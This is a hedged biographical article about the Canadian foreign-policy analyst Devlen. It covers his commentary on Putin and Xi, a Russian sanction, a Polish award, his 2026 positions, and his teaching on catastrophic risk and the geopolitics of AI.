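Devlen became a regular commentator in Canadian newspapers during the war, with articles in the *Toronto Sun* and *Toronto Star* within a month of the invasion. In the *National Post* that October, Devlen (2022) described the world that Putin and Xi would build as a strict hierarchy in which only some states were truly sovereign. He saw this most clearly in Putin's attitude to the former Soviet republics. The same idea appears in the 2021 paper as an "Animal Farm" view of sovereignty, after George Orwell's novel in which some animals are more equal than others. If Putin believes this, he objects to Ukraine making its own choices at all, and a new border would not end the conflict.

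On 24 March 2023, two days after Xi ended a state visit to Moscow, the same newspaper ran *Putin and Xi driven to make authoritarianism the standard worldwide* (Devlen, 2023). The headline, which an editor may have written, goes further than the 2021 paper, in which the two leaders wanted a world "safe for autocracy". A government that wants safety, rather than to spread its system, might settle for being left alone. The more modest claim fits Russia's and China's record better, because both work willingly with elected governments that don't criticise them.

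On 14 September 2022 the institute published remarks that Devlen had prepared as evidence to Parliament, probably for a committee of the House of Commons, where he has testified. The specific committee is unconfirmed. He also interviewed Alex Dalziel about Russia and China in the Arctic for *Double Trouble*, a podcast series on the two powers carried by the institute's *Inside Policy Talks*. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, supported both the series and the 2020 collection.

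### A Russian sanction and a Polish medal

Russia sanctioned Devlen in April 2022, according to his Statecraft profile. This is plausible because Russia was then barring Canadian officials, journalists and commentators in retaliation for Canada's sanctions, but the exact day and the official reason are unknown. According to the same profile, Poland awarded him the Gold Cross of Merit in June 2025, the highest of three grades of a state decoration for service to the country or its citizens.

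Poland's ambassador presented the same medal to a priest, Antoni Degutis, at a ceremony in Ottawa on 17 June 2025, according to the priest's religious order (OMI, 2025). Devlen may have received his at the same ceremony, though the order doesn't mention him. The reason for Devlen's award is unknown.

### Positions in late 2026

Devlen most recently became a senior fellow at the Centre for Strategic Statecraft, a think tank that wants Canada to link its foreign policy more closely to its industry, technology and defence. The centre launched on 8 September, with Vina Nadjibulla as chief executive (Centre for Strategic Statecraft, 2026). Jonathan Berkshire Miller, also a senior fellow there, wrote a 2020 paper with Devlen for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute on small coalitions of democracies.

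Devlen held all the positions below in September 2026. Each date comes from the earliest dated evidence for that position, so he may have started sooner.

| Position | Earliest dated evidence |
|---|---|
| Senior fellow, Macdonald-Laurier Institute | March 2021, Macdonald-Laurier Institute |
| Adjunct research professor, Carleton University | March 2021, Devlen |
| Co-founder and principal, Pendulum Geopolitical Advisory, a small Ottawa consultancy | December 2025, Carleton University |
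| Founding board member, Alliance for Global Security | January 2026, NATO Association of Canada |
| Associate editor, *Journal of Geoeconomics* | September 2026, Statecraft profile |
| Senior fellow, Montreal Institute for Global Security | September 2026, Statecraft profile |
| Senior fellow, Centre for Strategic Statecraft | 5 September 2026, Centre for Strategic Statecraft |

In January 2026, the NATO Association of Canada still listed him as a member of the journal's editorial board, so he probably became associate editor later that year.

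### From existential risk to the geopolitics of AI

Devlen was teaching about AI as a possible cause of catastrophe by 2019–20. His course at the University of Copenhagen covered events that could end civilisation or wipe out humanity, and "black swans", improbable events with enormous but less severe effects. The examples included superintelligent AI, misused nanotechnology, catastrophic climate change and terrorism with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Students read Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* and a collection on global catastrophic risk edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among other texts. Devlen also planned a simulation exercise with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

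These subjects are a poor fit for the kind of forecasting that made him a Superforecaster. Nobody can estimate how often human extinction happens from past cases, and mistakes about very rare events barely affect the Brier score. On average, a wrong probability adds the square of the error to the score, so a forecaster who says 0.1 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent adds only 0.000081, despite underestimating the danger tenfold. It would take an enormous number of questions to tell a good forecaster of such events from a bad one, which is a reason to teach the subject with simulations and planning exercises as well.

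AI appears only briefly in the 2021 paper, where Devlen quotes Kendall-Taylor and Shullman on data for training AI as one area where Russia and China could help each other. By September 2026 he was teaching a course on the geopolitics of AI at Carleton, and his Statecraft profile listed the subject among his main interests. The profiles stored in December 2025 and January 2026 don't mention it, so the interest may be recent, though those profiles are short. The year the course began is unknown.

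The Centre for Strategic Statecraft has an AI and Quantum Initiative, which aims to turn Canadian research into products, investment and industrial capacity with help from trusted foreign partners. It is unknown whether Devlen works on it. No known syllabus, article or talk gives his views on AI risk, timelines or governance.
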